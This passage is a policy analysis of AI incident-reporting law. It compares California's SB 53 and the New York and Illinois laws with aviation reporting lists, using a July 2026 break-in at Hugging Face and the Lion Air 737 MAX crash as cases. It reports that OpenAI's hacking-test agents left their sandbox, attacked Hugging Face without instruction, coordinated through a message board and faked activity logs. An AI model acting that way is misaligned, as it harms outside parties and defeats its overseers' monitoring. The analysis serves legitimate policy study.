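Causation is harder to establish than in the hiring case because nobody can repeat the conversation with a different chatbot and compare the outcomes. Suicide also usually has several causes. Investigators could check whether the chatbot described a method or discouraged the user from seeking help, and how soon afterwards the user died. Such evidence might make a link reasonably likely without proving it. The Act does not explain how much a system must contribute to have "indirectly" led to a death, so one company might report only cases of explicit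 encouragement while another might report any death that followed a conversation about suicide.

The duty to report would also depend on the technology behind the chatbot. General-purpose chatbots are not normally high-risk systems, so Article 73 would not usually apply. If the chatbot ran on a model with systemic risk, the model's developer would have to report the death. A developer that followed the Code would have to do so within 10 days of learning that the model was involved. If the chatbot ran on a smaller model, there might be no duty to report under the AI Act, even though the harm was the same.

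#### An agent in somebody else's system

The evidence is much better when an AI agent guesses a password, enters another company's computer system, reads some files and leaves without changing anything. The agent's developer should have records of each command, and the system's owner may have records of the login. Either could discover the intrusion within hours or days, and matching the two sets of records would show what caused it. Arnold and Llerena (2026) report in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that OpenAI identified its own agents as the cause of the July 2026 break-in five days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

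It is hard to decide whether the intrusion caused any harm. Nobody died, no infrastructure failed and the files are intact. If the files contained personal data, the agent's access might have infringed the owner's or the developer's obligations to protect privacy, but under the draft guidance the infringement would also have to be significant and large-scale to count. The cost of investigating the intrusion is a financial loss, which the OECD counts as harm to property. The intrusion could therefore be an AI incident under the OECD's definition without being a serious incident under the AI Act. If it isn't an AI incident, the OECD would class it as a hazard. The Code's category of cybersecurity breaches fits the event best, if the breach is serious.

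Lawyers and commentators disagree about whether even the much larger break-in at Hugging Face was reportable under the EU AI Act. Bastians and Herbosch argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that it was, but that future incidents may not be. Hennis doubts in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (2026) that OpenAI had to report it. OpenAI informed the AI Office anyway, but a less willing company could rely on the narrower reading of the Act. Uuk reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) that in November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their recent incidents, including how many there had been and where the EU was affected.

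## US state lists of AI safety incidents and the July 2026 break-in

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require developers of the most capable AI models to report "critical safety incidents". The EU AI Act's definition names only kinds of harm, but these laws also name events, such as the theft of a model or the loss of control over one. Most of these events count only if somebody has already been hurt, though. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and California officials said the break-in fell below the reporting threshold.

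### The four items in California's law

Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the text in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a critical safety incident is any of the following:

| Item | What happens | Harm condition |
|---|---|---|
| **Weights** | Someone accesses, modifies or takes a frontier model's weights without authorisation | It "results in death or bodily injury" |
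| **Catastrophic harm** | A "catastrophic risk" becomes reality | Harm has resulted |
| **Loss of control** | Control over a frontier model is lost | It causes death or bodily injury |
| **Deception** | A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour | It "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" |

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

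- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The thresholds produce odd results. A developer that loses control of a model must report it if one person breaks a wrist as a result. If the loss of control instead causes $900 million in property damage but no injuries, neither the item on loss of control nor the one on catastrophic harm applies.

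Only the item on deception can apply before anyone has suffered harm, and its threshold is much higher than those for potential harm in aviation. An airline captain must report jet blast that "has or could have endangered" a single person, while a model's deception is reportable only if it shows a materially greater risk of a disaster with more than 50 victims or $1 billion in damage.

The wording on weights differs even more from aviation's. Suppose a thief copies a frontier model's weights and the developer finds out the next day. If the law covered thefts that "could have" endangered someone, the developer would probably have to report this one immediately. Under SB 53, the item on weights does not apply until the theft results in an injury or death. Because the thief has the copy, the developer may never learn of the injury or be able to connect it to the theft. A company that follows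 the EU's Code of Practice would have to report a serious theft of this kind within five days.

Developers must report incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent danger, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The 24-hour deadline gives less early warning than it seems to, because the event must already match one of the four items on the list. Unless the model has deceived its developer, the duty begins only after some harm has occurred and more is likely.

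Any company, regardless of revenue, must report incidents if it has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the emergency office does not have to review their reports.

### How the list became narrower

Two months before the bill passed, its list was considerably wider. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 16 July 2025, sets out the earlier wording. The committee's analysis for a hearing on 11 September, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), has the wording that became law.

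| Item | July 2025 | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| **Weights** | Any unauthorised access, modification or theft | Only if it results in death or bodily injury |
| **Catastrophic harm** | More than 100 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| **Loss of control** | Death, bodily injury, or damage to "rights in money or property" | Death or bodily injury |
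| **Deception** | Any, outside an evaluation designed to elicit it | The same, but only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk |

In July 2025, the item on model weights was as simple as the aviation item "any rejected take-off", because a security engineer could apply it without knowing what the thief planned to do. Carnegie Endowment (2025) described unauthorised access to weights as a trigger for reporting in both the California bill and a similar one in New York.

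Lawmakers widened the item on catastrophic harm by halving the number of victims it requires, but they also narrowed the conduct that counts. The earlier version covered a model that could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". The final version requires the model to act without meaningful human oversight, so an attack in which a criminal uses the model as an assistant no longer qualifies, however much damage it does.

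The committee wrote in September that lawmakers had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", and that one change limited some incidents to "those that actually result in harm". Lawmakers also dropped a requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, while the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations opposed it unless lawmakers amended it.

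Part of the opposition to the bill concerned reporting. In Route Fifty's *California, New York could become first states to enact laws* (2025), Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association criticised its "vague disclosure and reporting mandates" as a new burden on companies. Winshell's *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025) attributes the weakening of the bill to industry lobbying. The sponsors also had reason to avoid a second veto, since Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, a year earlier.

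Some of the wording is vague, but the earlier item on model weights was not. Adding "results in death or bodily injury" made that item harder to apply, because the developer now has to trace the consequences of a theft. The change did more to reduce the number of reportable events than to clarify them.

Lawmakers also changed who would receive the reports. The July version sent them to the attorney general, who enforces the law, and the final version sent them to the emergency office. A short list of grave events suits an emergency office better than a long list of minor ones, but the committee said it narrowed the list because of the opposition.

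The final list fits poorly with the committee's stated purpose of identifying potential harms "before escalating into catastrophes". The committee's own example of an event needing an immediate warning was a developer discovering that its model had helped develop a bioweapon. Read literally, the four items don't cover that discovery until the weapon has harmed somebody, unless the model also deceived its developer.

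### What OpenAI's agents reached

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the company had switched off the safety filters that normally stop the models from carrying out cyberattacks. The models were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but they got onto the open internet and attacked Hugging Face, apparently because they expected to find material there that would help them on the test. Nobody had told them to leave the environment or attack another company.

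According to the California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for a hearing, the agents entered parts of the systems that run Hugging Face's live service, obtained login credentials, took over computing resources belonging to others and reached accounts on several other online services. The paper cites Hugging Face's count of 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. When KQED reported on the event later that month, it was still unclear whether the agents had taken customers' or partners' data.

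The evaluator METR later investigated with OpenAI's permission. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, METR found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a message board where they could communicate, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Some had also faked parts of their activity logs.

### The break-in under each item

The item on weights doesn't apply, because KQED and the Assembly describe access to Hugging Face's systems and credentials, not to the weights of a frontier model. Even if the agents had copied such weights, the item would apply only if the copying had resulted in an injury or death.

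The agents' conduct fits the item on catastrophic harm, because they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded OpenAI's control, which are two of the three kinds of conduct in the definition. But the result does not fit, because nobody died and the published accounts do not suggest damage anywhere near $1 billion.

The break-in also falls outside the loss-of-control item only because nobody was hurt. SB 53 does not define "loss of control", but most ordinary definitions would cover agents that leave a test environment and attack a company nobody told them to attack.

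The July 2025 wording could have changed this result, because it covered loss of control that damaged "rights in money or property", with no minimum amount. Hugging Face had to deal with the attack, and the agents used other people's computing resources without permission. Lawyers could dispute whether either counts as damage to property rights, but OpenAI would have had a much weaker case for not reporting. The amendment later that summer therefore probably removed this kind of event from the list.

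#### Did the agents deceive OpenAI?

Whether the item on deception applies is much less clear. It has four parts, and the break-in arguably meets at least three of them.

Faking activity logs is a deceptive technique. If the agents faked the logs to hide their actions from OpenAI, they used that technique against the developer and could have subverted its monitoring. METR's finding about the logs is therefore more relevant to SB 53 than the number of agents involved.

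The law also has an exception for evaluations, but it applies only to the item on deception and covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", which means deceiving the developer. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking. An agent that faked its logs during that test was arguably doing something the test was not meant to elicit, so the exception would not apply. KQED reads the law more broadly, as expressly excluding the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running, and Mission Local also describes the law as limited to incidents outside an evaluation.

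The remaining question is whether the deception showed a "materially increased catastrophic risk". Hundreds of agents attacked a real company without human direction, and some of them concealed what they had done, which supports the view that it did. But the agents seem to have been trying to get a better test result, and nothing they did came close to killing 50 people. The law doesn't specify how large the increase must be or what to compare it with, so competent lawyers could disagree, and the developer has to decide first.

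That decision also depends on evidence that the developer controls. METR's investigation was voluntary and covered only 18 days, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity as early as May. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that state laws require reports but do not specify what evidence developers must keep. If OpenAI had deleted the logs, nobody could have established whether the item on deception applied.

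### What California officials said

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the event "did not meet the threshold" for a report. A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that lawmakers had not meant the law to cover every cybersecurity problem at an AI company. Neither remark explains why the item on deception did not apply.

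Snow spoke before METR published its findings in late August, so the conclusion may have been based on less evidence about the faked logs. The Assembly's background paper for the same hearing summarised reportable incidents as those resulting in death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. It omits deception, the only item that might have covered the break-in.

Snow's view matters because the emergency office receives the reports, but a court could read the item on deception differently.

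Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was "no secret" that no frontier company met the thresholds for a report when the law passed. This suggests that lawmakers expected few or no reports at first. Bauer-Kahan also said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told KQED in July that SB 53 was still a strong law, though more work remained as AI developed. By September, he was arguing that the veto had been a mistake and that SB 1047 would have covered the break-in. That bill would have required cybersecurity safeguards before training began, as well as outside audits, so it might have applied to OpenAI's testing whether or not the event was reportable.

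Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The law requires the Department of Technology to recommend updates each year, but only to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". These definitions determine which companies the law covers. The department does not have to review which events those companies must report.

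Attorney General Rob Bonta separately subpoenaed OpenAI, as CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* (2026) reports, and then sued the company on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices. CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026) also describes the central allegation as a lack of safeguards. This allegation concerns what OpenAI should have done to prevent the attack, so the state can pursue it whether or not OpenAI had a duty to report.

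A lawsuit can therefore address an event that a reporting law does not cover, but only if the state finds out about it. In this case, Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and OpenAI then identified its own agents as the cause. OpenAI also said it had been in contact with law enforcement. Under the emergency office's reading of SB 53, OpenAI could have kept the event to itself if the agents had reached a company that failed to notice them.

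### The change OpenAI asked for

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models that are still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor those models for potential serious incidents, which OpenAI defined as "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* quotes the wording from a LinkedIn post.

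This describes what the model does and requires only that that behavior could cause the stated result. It would almost certainly have covered the attack on Hugging Face. It is also easier to apply than the item on deception, because nobody has to estimate the risk of a catastrophe.

However, the proposal would not cover an agent that escapes its test environment without affecting anyone else's systems, although the same escape could be much more serious the next time. It also might not cover an agent that broke into another company only to use its computers, if the agent could not have compromised confidential information.

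The request was also mainly about monitoring. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, describes it as going beyond reporting and requiring developers to watch for such conduct during development. A duty to monitor helps only the developer unless the law also requires the developer to report what it finds. To make the new kind of incident reportable, California would have to add it to the definition of a critical safety incident.

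OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, so its request drew some suspicion. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra costs could create a "moat" that protects established companies from smaller competitors, though he accepted that the protections might be necessary. Cost to small companies is a weaker objection to wider reporting than to constant monitoring, because SB 53 applies only to developers that can afford a very large training run.

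California's legislative session had only days left when OpenAI made its request. No amendment to the definition appears to have passed by December 2026.

### New York and Illinois

The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the legislature first passed in 2025 had a wider reporting trigger than SB 53. According to a comparison by CCIA, an industry association, developers would have had to report a "safety incident" within 72 hours of learning of it or reasonably believing that it had occurred. The Act defined "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

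The bill also counted several kinds of event as safety incidents if they gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if no such harm occurred. These included a frontier model acting autonomously without a user's request, unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights and a critical failure of technical controls.

The break-in would probably have met that definition. No one had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, and the controls meant to isolate them failed. OpenAI could still have argued that the event was not evidence of an increased risk of 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. But the event would not have had to involve deception or injury to be reportable.

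Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the amendment became law in March 2026 and brought New York's law into line with California's, apart from some differences such as a shorter reporting deadline. The amendment kept the Act's 72-hour deadline but dropped its broader definition of an incident.

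Illinois followed in mid-2026 with a law based on the other two. KPMG, a consultancy, compares the three states and gives a single definition of a critical safety incident. The definition's examples include unauthorised access to model weights that results in death or bodily injury, a catastrophic risk that materialises, and deception that subverts a developer's controls.

Based on their wording, the amended New York law and the Illinois law would therefore probably have treated the break-in as California's law did. The items that require injury or catastrophic harm would not have applied, and whether the item on deception applied would have been debatable. New York's shorter deadline would have made no difference, because deadlines apply only to reportable events.

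California and New York had each considered wording that would probably have covered the break-in but replaced it before July 2026, so the gap was not simply a failure to foresee that an AI agent might attack another company. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk mentions cyberattacks without human oversight, but it covers only much larger disasters.

In September 2026, the sponsors of the three laws, Wiener, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois, issued a joint statement calling the agents' behaviour "alarming". KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that they asked the leading AI companies to agree on an industry-wide safety pact. Such a pact could work faster than three separate amendments, but it would depend on companies being willing to join.

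### Federal proposals

No federal law yet defines which AI incidents developers must report. By early December 2026, the AI policy publication Transformer had counted three major proposals in Congress: Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. According to its sponsor's summary, the FRONTIER Act would override state rules on incident reporting, including those in California, New York and Illinois. If it passed in that form, a federal trigger that covered break-ins during testing would make them reportable nationwide, but one as narrow as California's would leave them out and could stop those states from adding them. The SAFE AI Act would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might learn of an event that no list includes.

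SB 53 lets the emergency office accept compliance with a federal standard instead of California's, as long as the federal standard is "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's. Because California's reporting trigger is narrow, a federal standard could qualify without including near misses.

The White House has used much broader language. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that the White House's new AI task force told developers in October to immediately disclose incidents involving their models. The task force put a defence official in charge of designing a process for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents. "Incidents involving their models" could cover anything from a break-in to a wrong answer, so the officials designing the process will have to make the same choices as the states.

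### The case for a narrow list

A short list of reportable incidents helps an emergency office focus on emergencies. If developers had to report every attempt by an agent to exceed its permissions, staff could spend their time reading about failed logins and miss a serious incident. California already has a cybersecurity centre that collects information about threats and coordinates the response, so the AI law does not need to cover every hack. With a short list, companies also know that a report means something serious has happened.

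There is also a case for caution about the details. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) supports mandatory transparency as a starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. A long list written in 2025 might have named the wrong events and made companies spend time reporting them. SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and to send the emergency office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The state can therefore learn something about risks without a report of each event.

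These arguments justify a narrow trigger for reports due within 24 hours. They are less convincing for reports due within 15 days, which come too late to help in an emergency and are more useful for learning. Slightly wider reporting would also add little work. Very few companies have trained models above the law's threshold, and there were only about half a dozen known break-ins during AI tests in the summer of 2026, including those by other companies' models. There may have been others that nobody disclosed, but an office that could not handle a few dozen reports a year would be poorly prepared for an emergency.

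Risk assessments are not a good substitute for incident reports either, because they describe what a company thinks could happen, and an incident can show that the company was wrong. OpenAI, for example, presumably expected its isolated environment to stay isolated.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, gives a further reason to widen the list. It describes SB 53 as an attempt to produce evidence for future policy by trusting companies to manage risks while letting the government check their claims. It recognises that acting too early could lock in ineffective policies, but concludes that California will need to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The current trigger makes that difficult because it excludes the most informative event of the law's first year. From January 2027, the emergency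 office must publish an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed. If it applies the same threshold to similar events, the first summary may contain very little.

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, recommends adding near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use to the events developers must report. It also proposes testing legal protection for developers that report early and candidly. As in aviation, a wider duty would work better with this protection, because a developer may be the only party that knows about a near miss. California has so far combined a narrow duty to report with a lawsuit over an event that OpenAI disclosed voluntarily. The suit may encourage better safeguards, but it also gives other companies a reason to disclose no more than the law requires.

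Even with a longer list of reportable events, many developers would have no duty to report. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites a University of Toronto experiment in which freely available models, small enough to run on local computers, powered a worm that adapted as it spread between devices. A company that trained such a model with less computing power than SB 53's threshold would not have to report an attack, even if people died. The law only encourages developers to report incidents involving models below the threshold.

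## The arguments for specific lists and for general tests

California's lawmakers named four kinds of AI incident but made most of them depend on harm, so their law has some of the weaknesses of both lists and harm-based definitions. Legal scholars have compared these two methods for half a century under the names "rules" and "standards". A list is a set of rules, which specify in advance what the law covers, such as driving faster than 55 miles per hour. A harm-based definition is a standard, which leaves someone to decide afterwards what the law covers, such as whether a driver's speed was excessive.

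### Rules and standards

In *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking*, Ehrlich and Posner (1974) weighed the benefits of making laws more precise against the drawbacks. A more precise law is easier to obey and makes disputes cheaper to settle. But it costs more to write, catches some harmless conduct, misses some harmful conduct, and goes out of date sooner.

Diver (1983), in *Optimal Administrative Precision*, argued that a rule should have a clear, shared meaning, be easy to apply, and fit its purpose. Diver showed how these aims conflict by comparing three ways to ground unsafe airline pilots. An age limit of 60 is clear and easy to apply, but it grounds some healthy pilots and lets some unfit younger ones fly. A ban on anyone who poses an unreasonable risk of an accident fits the purpose, but pilots can't tell whom it covers. Detailed medical tables could be clear and fit the purpose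 well, but they would be hard to use. An entry such as "any rejected take-off" on a list of reportable events resembles the age limit.

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, concentrated on when somebody has to do the work. A rule costs more to create, because its drafters must study the question in advance. A standard costs more to apply, because everyone who acts under it has to work out what it requires, and so does any official or court that reviews their decision. Kaplow's main result is that the choice depends largely on how often the law will apply. If the same kind of event recurs often, the drafters' work pays for itself many times over. If events are rare and varied, much of that work goes into cases that never arise, and deciding afterwards is cheaper. In its simplest form, a rule costs less when:

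number of events × cost saved per event > extra cost of drafting

Suppose a precise item takes 500 hours longer to write than a general phrase and saves one hour of assessment each time somebody uses it. After 500 events, the time saved equals the extra time spent writing. Bird strikes would reach that number quickly, but an event that happens ten times a year would take 50 years.

This favours lists more clearly in aviation than in AI, where serious incidents have so far been few and varied. The difference may not last, because companies run many copies of the same model, so one kind of misbehaviour can recur often.

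Reporting also differs from the situation Kaplow analysed, in which a court or official gives a standard its meaning by judging what people did. Courts regularly decide what counts as excessive speed, but an event that a company decides not to report usually never reaches a court, so a general test can stay vague for years. That weakens the case for standards even where events are rare.

Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, separates the timing of a decision from the amount of detail in the law. The EU's aviation list covers harmless rejected take-offs because its item on them is simple. The drafters could have specified speeds and causes, as they specified distances for track deviations, but captains would then have had more to work out. Lawmakers can therefore choose how much over-inclusion to accept to keep a rule simple.

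The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, has generally favoured precision. For example, it urged the Securities and Exchange Commission to state its policies as rules "to the maximum feasible extent". That advice concerns how agencies tell people what they will decide. A reporting law raises a further problem, because the agency also depends on those same people to tell it when something has happened.

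### The case for lists

#### People recognise named events faster than they assess risk

A crew knows immediately that it has stopped a take-off, but may misjudge how dangerous the stop was. Kaplow's analysis also supports listing specific events, since people are more likely to follow a law if they can easily find out what it requires.

Some listed items are no easier to apply than a general test. For example, the EU's items on lost situational awareness and information security require the reporter to make a diagnosis. Long lists also take time to search. Drafters can fix these faults by naming things the reporter can observe and giving each group of reporters its own short list. They can also add observable signs to a general test, though each added sign makes the test more like a list.

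#### A company that judges its own harm has reason to find none

The company usually holds most of the evidence. It also bears the burden of reporting, including the risk of a lawsuit, while much of the benefit goes to other companies and the public. Under a general test, it can choose the most convenient interpretation of the test without lying. For instance, it can decide that an intruding AI agent could not have done serious harm because somebody would have stopped it.

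A dishonest company could hide a listed event too, and some companies report events they may not have to, as OpenAI did when it told the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in. But a company that hides a listed event knowingly breaks a clear duty, and an employee who objects can point to the item on the list. Accepting a lawyer's doubtful reading of "serious" is much easier. This argument for lists applies best to companies that want to obey the law at the lowest cost, which are probably more common than companies set on breaking it.

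#### Uniform triggers make counts comparable

An authority can compare two companies' totals if both report every event of the same kind. If each company decides for itself which events matter, the totals may differ only because the companies use different criteria. KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety investigator, gives a small example in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) on the Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX that crashed in October 2018. The airline's manual classed a fault as repetitive if it recurred twice on the same aircraft within 30 days, while its maintenance contractor's manual required three recurrences. The flight recorder showed one instrument fault three times in the days before the crash, but crews had logged it only twice.

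Totals also depend on other things, as the growth in European reports showed, but a list at least lets an airline estimate how many events went unreported. For example, it can compare the number of stall warnings in its flight data with the number its pilots reported. It can't do the same for "significant risks", because flight recorders don't record them as such.

#### Omissions are easier to prove

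To prove that a company failed to report a named event, an authority must show that the event happened and that the company knew about it. Under a general test, the authority must also show that the danger was great enough to require a report, and it may have to establish what someone believed at the time.

Under a list, people who must report their own mistakes may send a report that satisfies the listed item but leaves out how the mistake happened, especially if the law does not protect them as aviation law does. A list's advantage in proving violations also depends on records, and an AI company that keeps no logs of what its agents did can be as hard to catch under a list as under a general test.

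### The case for general tests

#### Nobody can name a failure before it has happened

An AI list written in 2022 might well have left out agents that attack other companies, just as the EU's aviation list left out drones. A general test would cover such events from the start. Defenders of lists reply that drafters can name a symptom without specifying the cause, as the EU did in 2026 with its item on systems that behave abnormally. The last flight the Lion Air aircraft completed is a good test of that reply, because its crew faced a fault in a system they had never heard of.

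#### Companies will satisfy the letter of a list

*General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 1997) notes that people devise schemes to get around simple legal commands, so lawmakers may have to add detail. For example, if an AI law required a report whenever an agent left an "isolated" test environment, a company could avoid reporting by no longer describing its environments as isolated.

Evasion is a bigger problem for tax rules than for lists of incidents. A taxpayer can arrange a transaction to fall just outside a rule, but no crew plans a rejected take-off to keep it off the list. The items that are easier to evade are those that depend on limits the company sets. An airline could report fewer unstable approaches by loosening its criteria for a stable one, and an AI developer could give its agents wider permissions so that fewer actions exceeded them. Drafters can avoid this by referring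 to limits that someone else sets, such as what a computer's owner has permitted. Companies can also evade general tests by assessing their own events generously.

#### Lists bring in trivial reports

Lion Air's safety office received 930 reports in December 2018. According to KNKT, 879 described occurrences, typically delays, abandoned landings, unruly passengers and aircraft defects, including some in the furnishings. Only 51 described hazards. Routine events can therefore fill a safety office's time, although the month may not have been typical because it came soon after the crash.

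Trivial reports can still reveal patterns, so the objection is mainly about the resources they take up, and its strength depends on how many trivial reports there are for each serious one.

#### Lists are slow to amend

The EU's delay over drones shows how long a list can stay out of date. Lawmakers can shorten such delays by putting the list in a regulation that an agency may change and setting a date for each review. A review can also make a list worse, as happened when Californian lawmakers narrowed SB 53 in two months.

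General tests can cover new kinds of event without new wording, but people then have to wait for guidance on what the existing wording means, as they have with the AI Act. Even so, companies must start assessing new kinds of event as soon as a general test is in force, which an out-of-date list does not require.

### The Lion Air flight of 28 October 2018

On the evening of 28 October, a Lion Air 737 MAX left Denpasar for Jakarta with 182 passengers. Engineers had just replaced the left sensor that measures the angle at which air meets the wing, and the new one read about 21 degrees too high. As the aircraft took off, the captain's stick shaker began to vibrate the control column, a warning that an aircraft is close to stalling. It continued until landing, about 96 minutes later.

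The false reading also triggered MCAS, software that moves part of the tail to push the nose down when the angle appears too steep. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals and training. According to KNKT, MCAS activated 12 times over about 3 minutes 40 seconds before the crew found the solution, which was to switch off the electric motor that moves the tail surface. They adjusted the surface by hand for the rest of the flight.

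The next morning a different crew took off in the same aircraft and could not control it. According to Aviation Safety Network, it crashed at 06:30, killing all 189 people on board.

#### The symptoms were on the list

Lion Air's operations manual listed events to report, including stall warnings ("stick-shaker") and "aircraft trim problems", which covers unwanted movement of the tail surface. The drafters had named what pilots would feel and see, so the list covered the MCAS failure on the first flight even though the pilots did not know the cause and could not have reported it by name.

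The captain's reports after landing left out some of the symptoms. In the maintenance log, the captain recorded that the airspeed displays disagreed, as did the altitude displays, and that a warning light about the feel of the controls had come on. The captain left out the stick shaker, believing the other problems had caused it, and did not mention switching off the motor. A separate safety report to the airline mentioned automatic trim "running to the wrong direction", which the captain put down to the difference in speed readings. That report also left out the stick shaker and switching off the motor.

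The captain had in effect reported a diagnosis and left out symptoms that it seemed to explain. The diagnosis was wrong, because all the symptoms came from the faulty sensor. Writing a report this way is common sense, but it is dangerous when the cause is unknown, because an expert may need a symptom that the reporter left out.

#### Why nobody acted on the report

The captain also sent the safety report to the airline's duty pilot, who was in Saudi Arabia. The duty pilot took it for "a daily aircraft problem" and did not ask for details or alert the safety office. That office was closed until Monday morning and acknowledged the report at about 08:30, two hours after the crash.

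In Jakarta, an engineer worked on the faults in the log. KNKT found that the official procedures for those faults did not test the sensor's readings, so they could not have revealed the problem. The cockpit recording from the next flight contains no discussion of the faults between the pilots.

A general test also covered the flight. Indonesian rules require airlines to notify KNKT quickly of any serious incident, which in aviation means a near-accident. The examples in the rules include failures that "caused or could have caused difficulties controlling the aircraft", and KNKT concluded that the flight met the definition. But the duty pilot had to judge the danger from a report that omitted the best evidence of it.

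Both triggers therefore covered the event, but neither led to action in time. The list had weaknesses that a drafter could correct. The operations manual only "encouraged" staff to report the events on it, although the airline's safety manual required them to. The airline's initial safety course covered hazard identification and three other subjects in one hour. The format for text-message reports included a "chronology of occurrence", which encourages people to write a narrative. A form with a tick box for each warning might have prompted the captain to mention the stick shaker.

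Even a complete safety report might not have saved the next flight, which left less than eight hours later, before the office opened. A complete entry in the maintenance log would have been more likely to save it, because the engineer and the next crew were both supposed to read the log.

The list did help afterwards. KNKT could state that the log entry fell short of the airline's guidance, because the guidance listed the stick shaker and the flight recorder had captured its activation. Boeing had also recorded 30 flights with stick-shaker activations between 2001 and 2018. The crew turned back on 21 of them, diverted on three and continued on five, so KNKT could show how unusual it was to fly on to Jakarta. Records of only the events that pilots considered dangerous would have been less useful for this comparison, because they would have left out the crews who saw no danger.

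#### Where naming symptoms stops working

Listing a symptom can reveal an unknown fault only if the drafters already know the symptom and the reporter can observe it. Stall warnings meet both conditions because they are long established, loud and the same in many aircraft. If a new kind of system fails silently, or in a way that nobody recognizes as a symptom, only a general test can cover the failure.

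The second flight involved a different list, the suspected emergencies in air traffic controllers' procedures. The crew told the controller that they had a "flight control problem", which was not on the list. The controller did not treat it as an emergency and gave the aircraft eight changes of heading, which added to the pilots' workload. Although the pilots had not declared an emergency, the case shows how people can take an event's absence from a list as evidence that it is not serious.

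### What a list costs

An example with invented numbers shows when the extra reports are worth having. Suppose 100 serious events happen in a year, and each produces at most one report. A list produces 3,000 reports, 95 of them about serious events, while a general test produces 200 reports, 60 of them about serious events.

By the share of reports that matter, the general test looks far better: 30% of its reports are serious, compared with about 3% of the list's. But that comparison ignores the 40 serious events the general test misses. What matters is how many extra reports the authority must handle for each extra serious event it hears about:

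(3,000 − 200) / (95 − 60) = 2,800 / 35 = 80

The list is worthwhile if one additional report of a serious event is worth more than the work of handling 80 reports, which is 80 hours if each takes an hour. A warning of a fault like the one on the Lion Air aircraft would easily justify that much work, but a leak of unimportant test data would not, so the answer depends on what the authority counts as serious.

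The threshold rises as the number of trivial events increases. The figures in the table are based on the assumption that people applying the general test filter out all the additional trivial events, so they still send 200 reports.

| Trivial reports under the list | All reports under the list | Required value of one more serious report |
|---|---|---|
| 2,905 | 3,000 | 80 times the handling cost |
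| 5,810 (twice as many) | 5,905 | 163 times |
| 29,050 (ten times as many) | 29,145 | 827 times |

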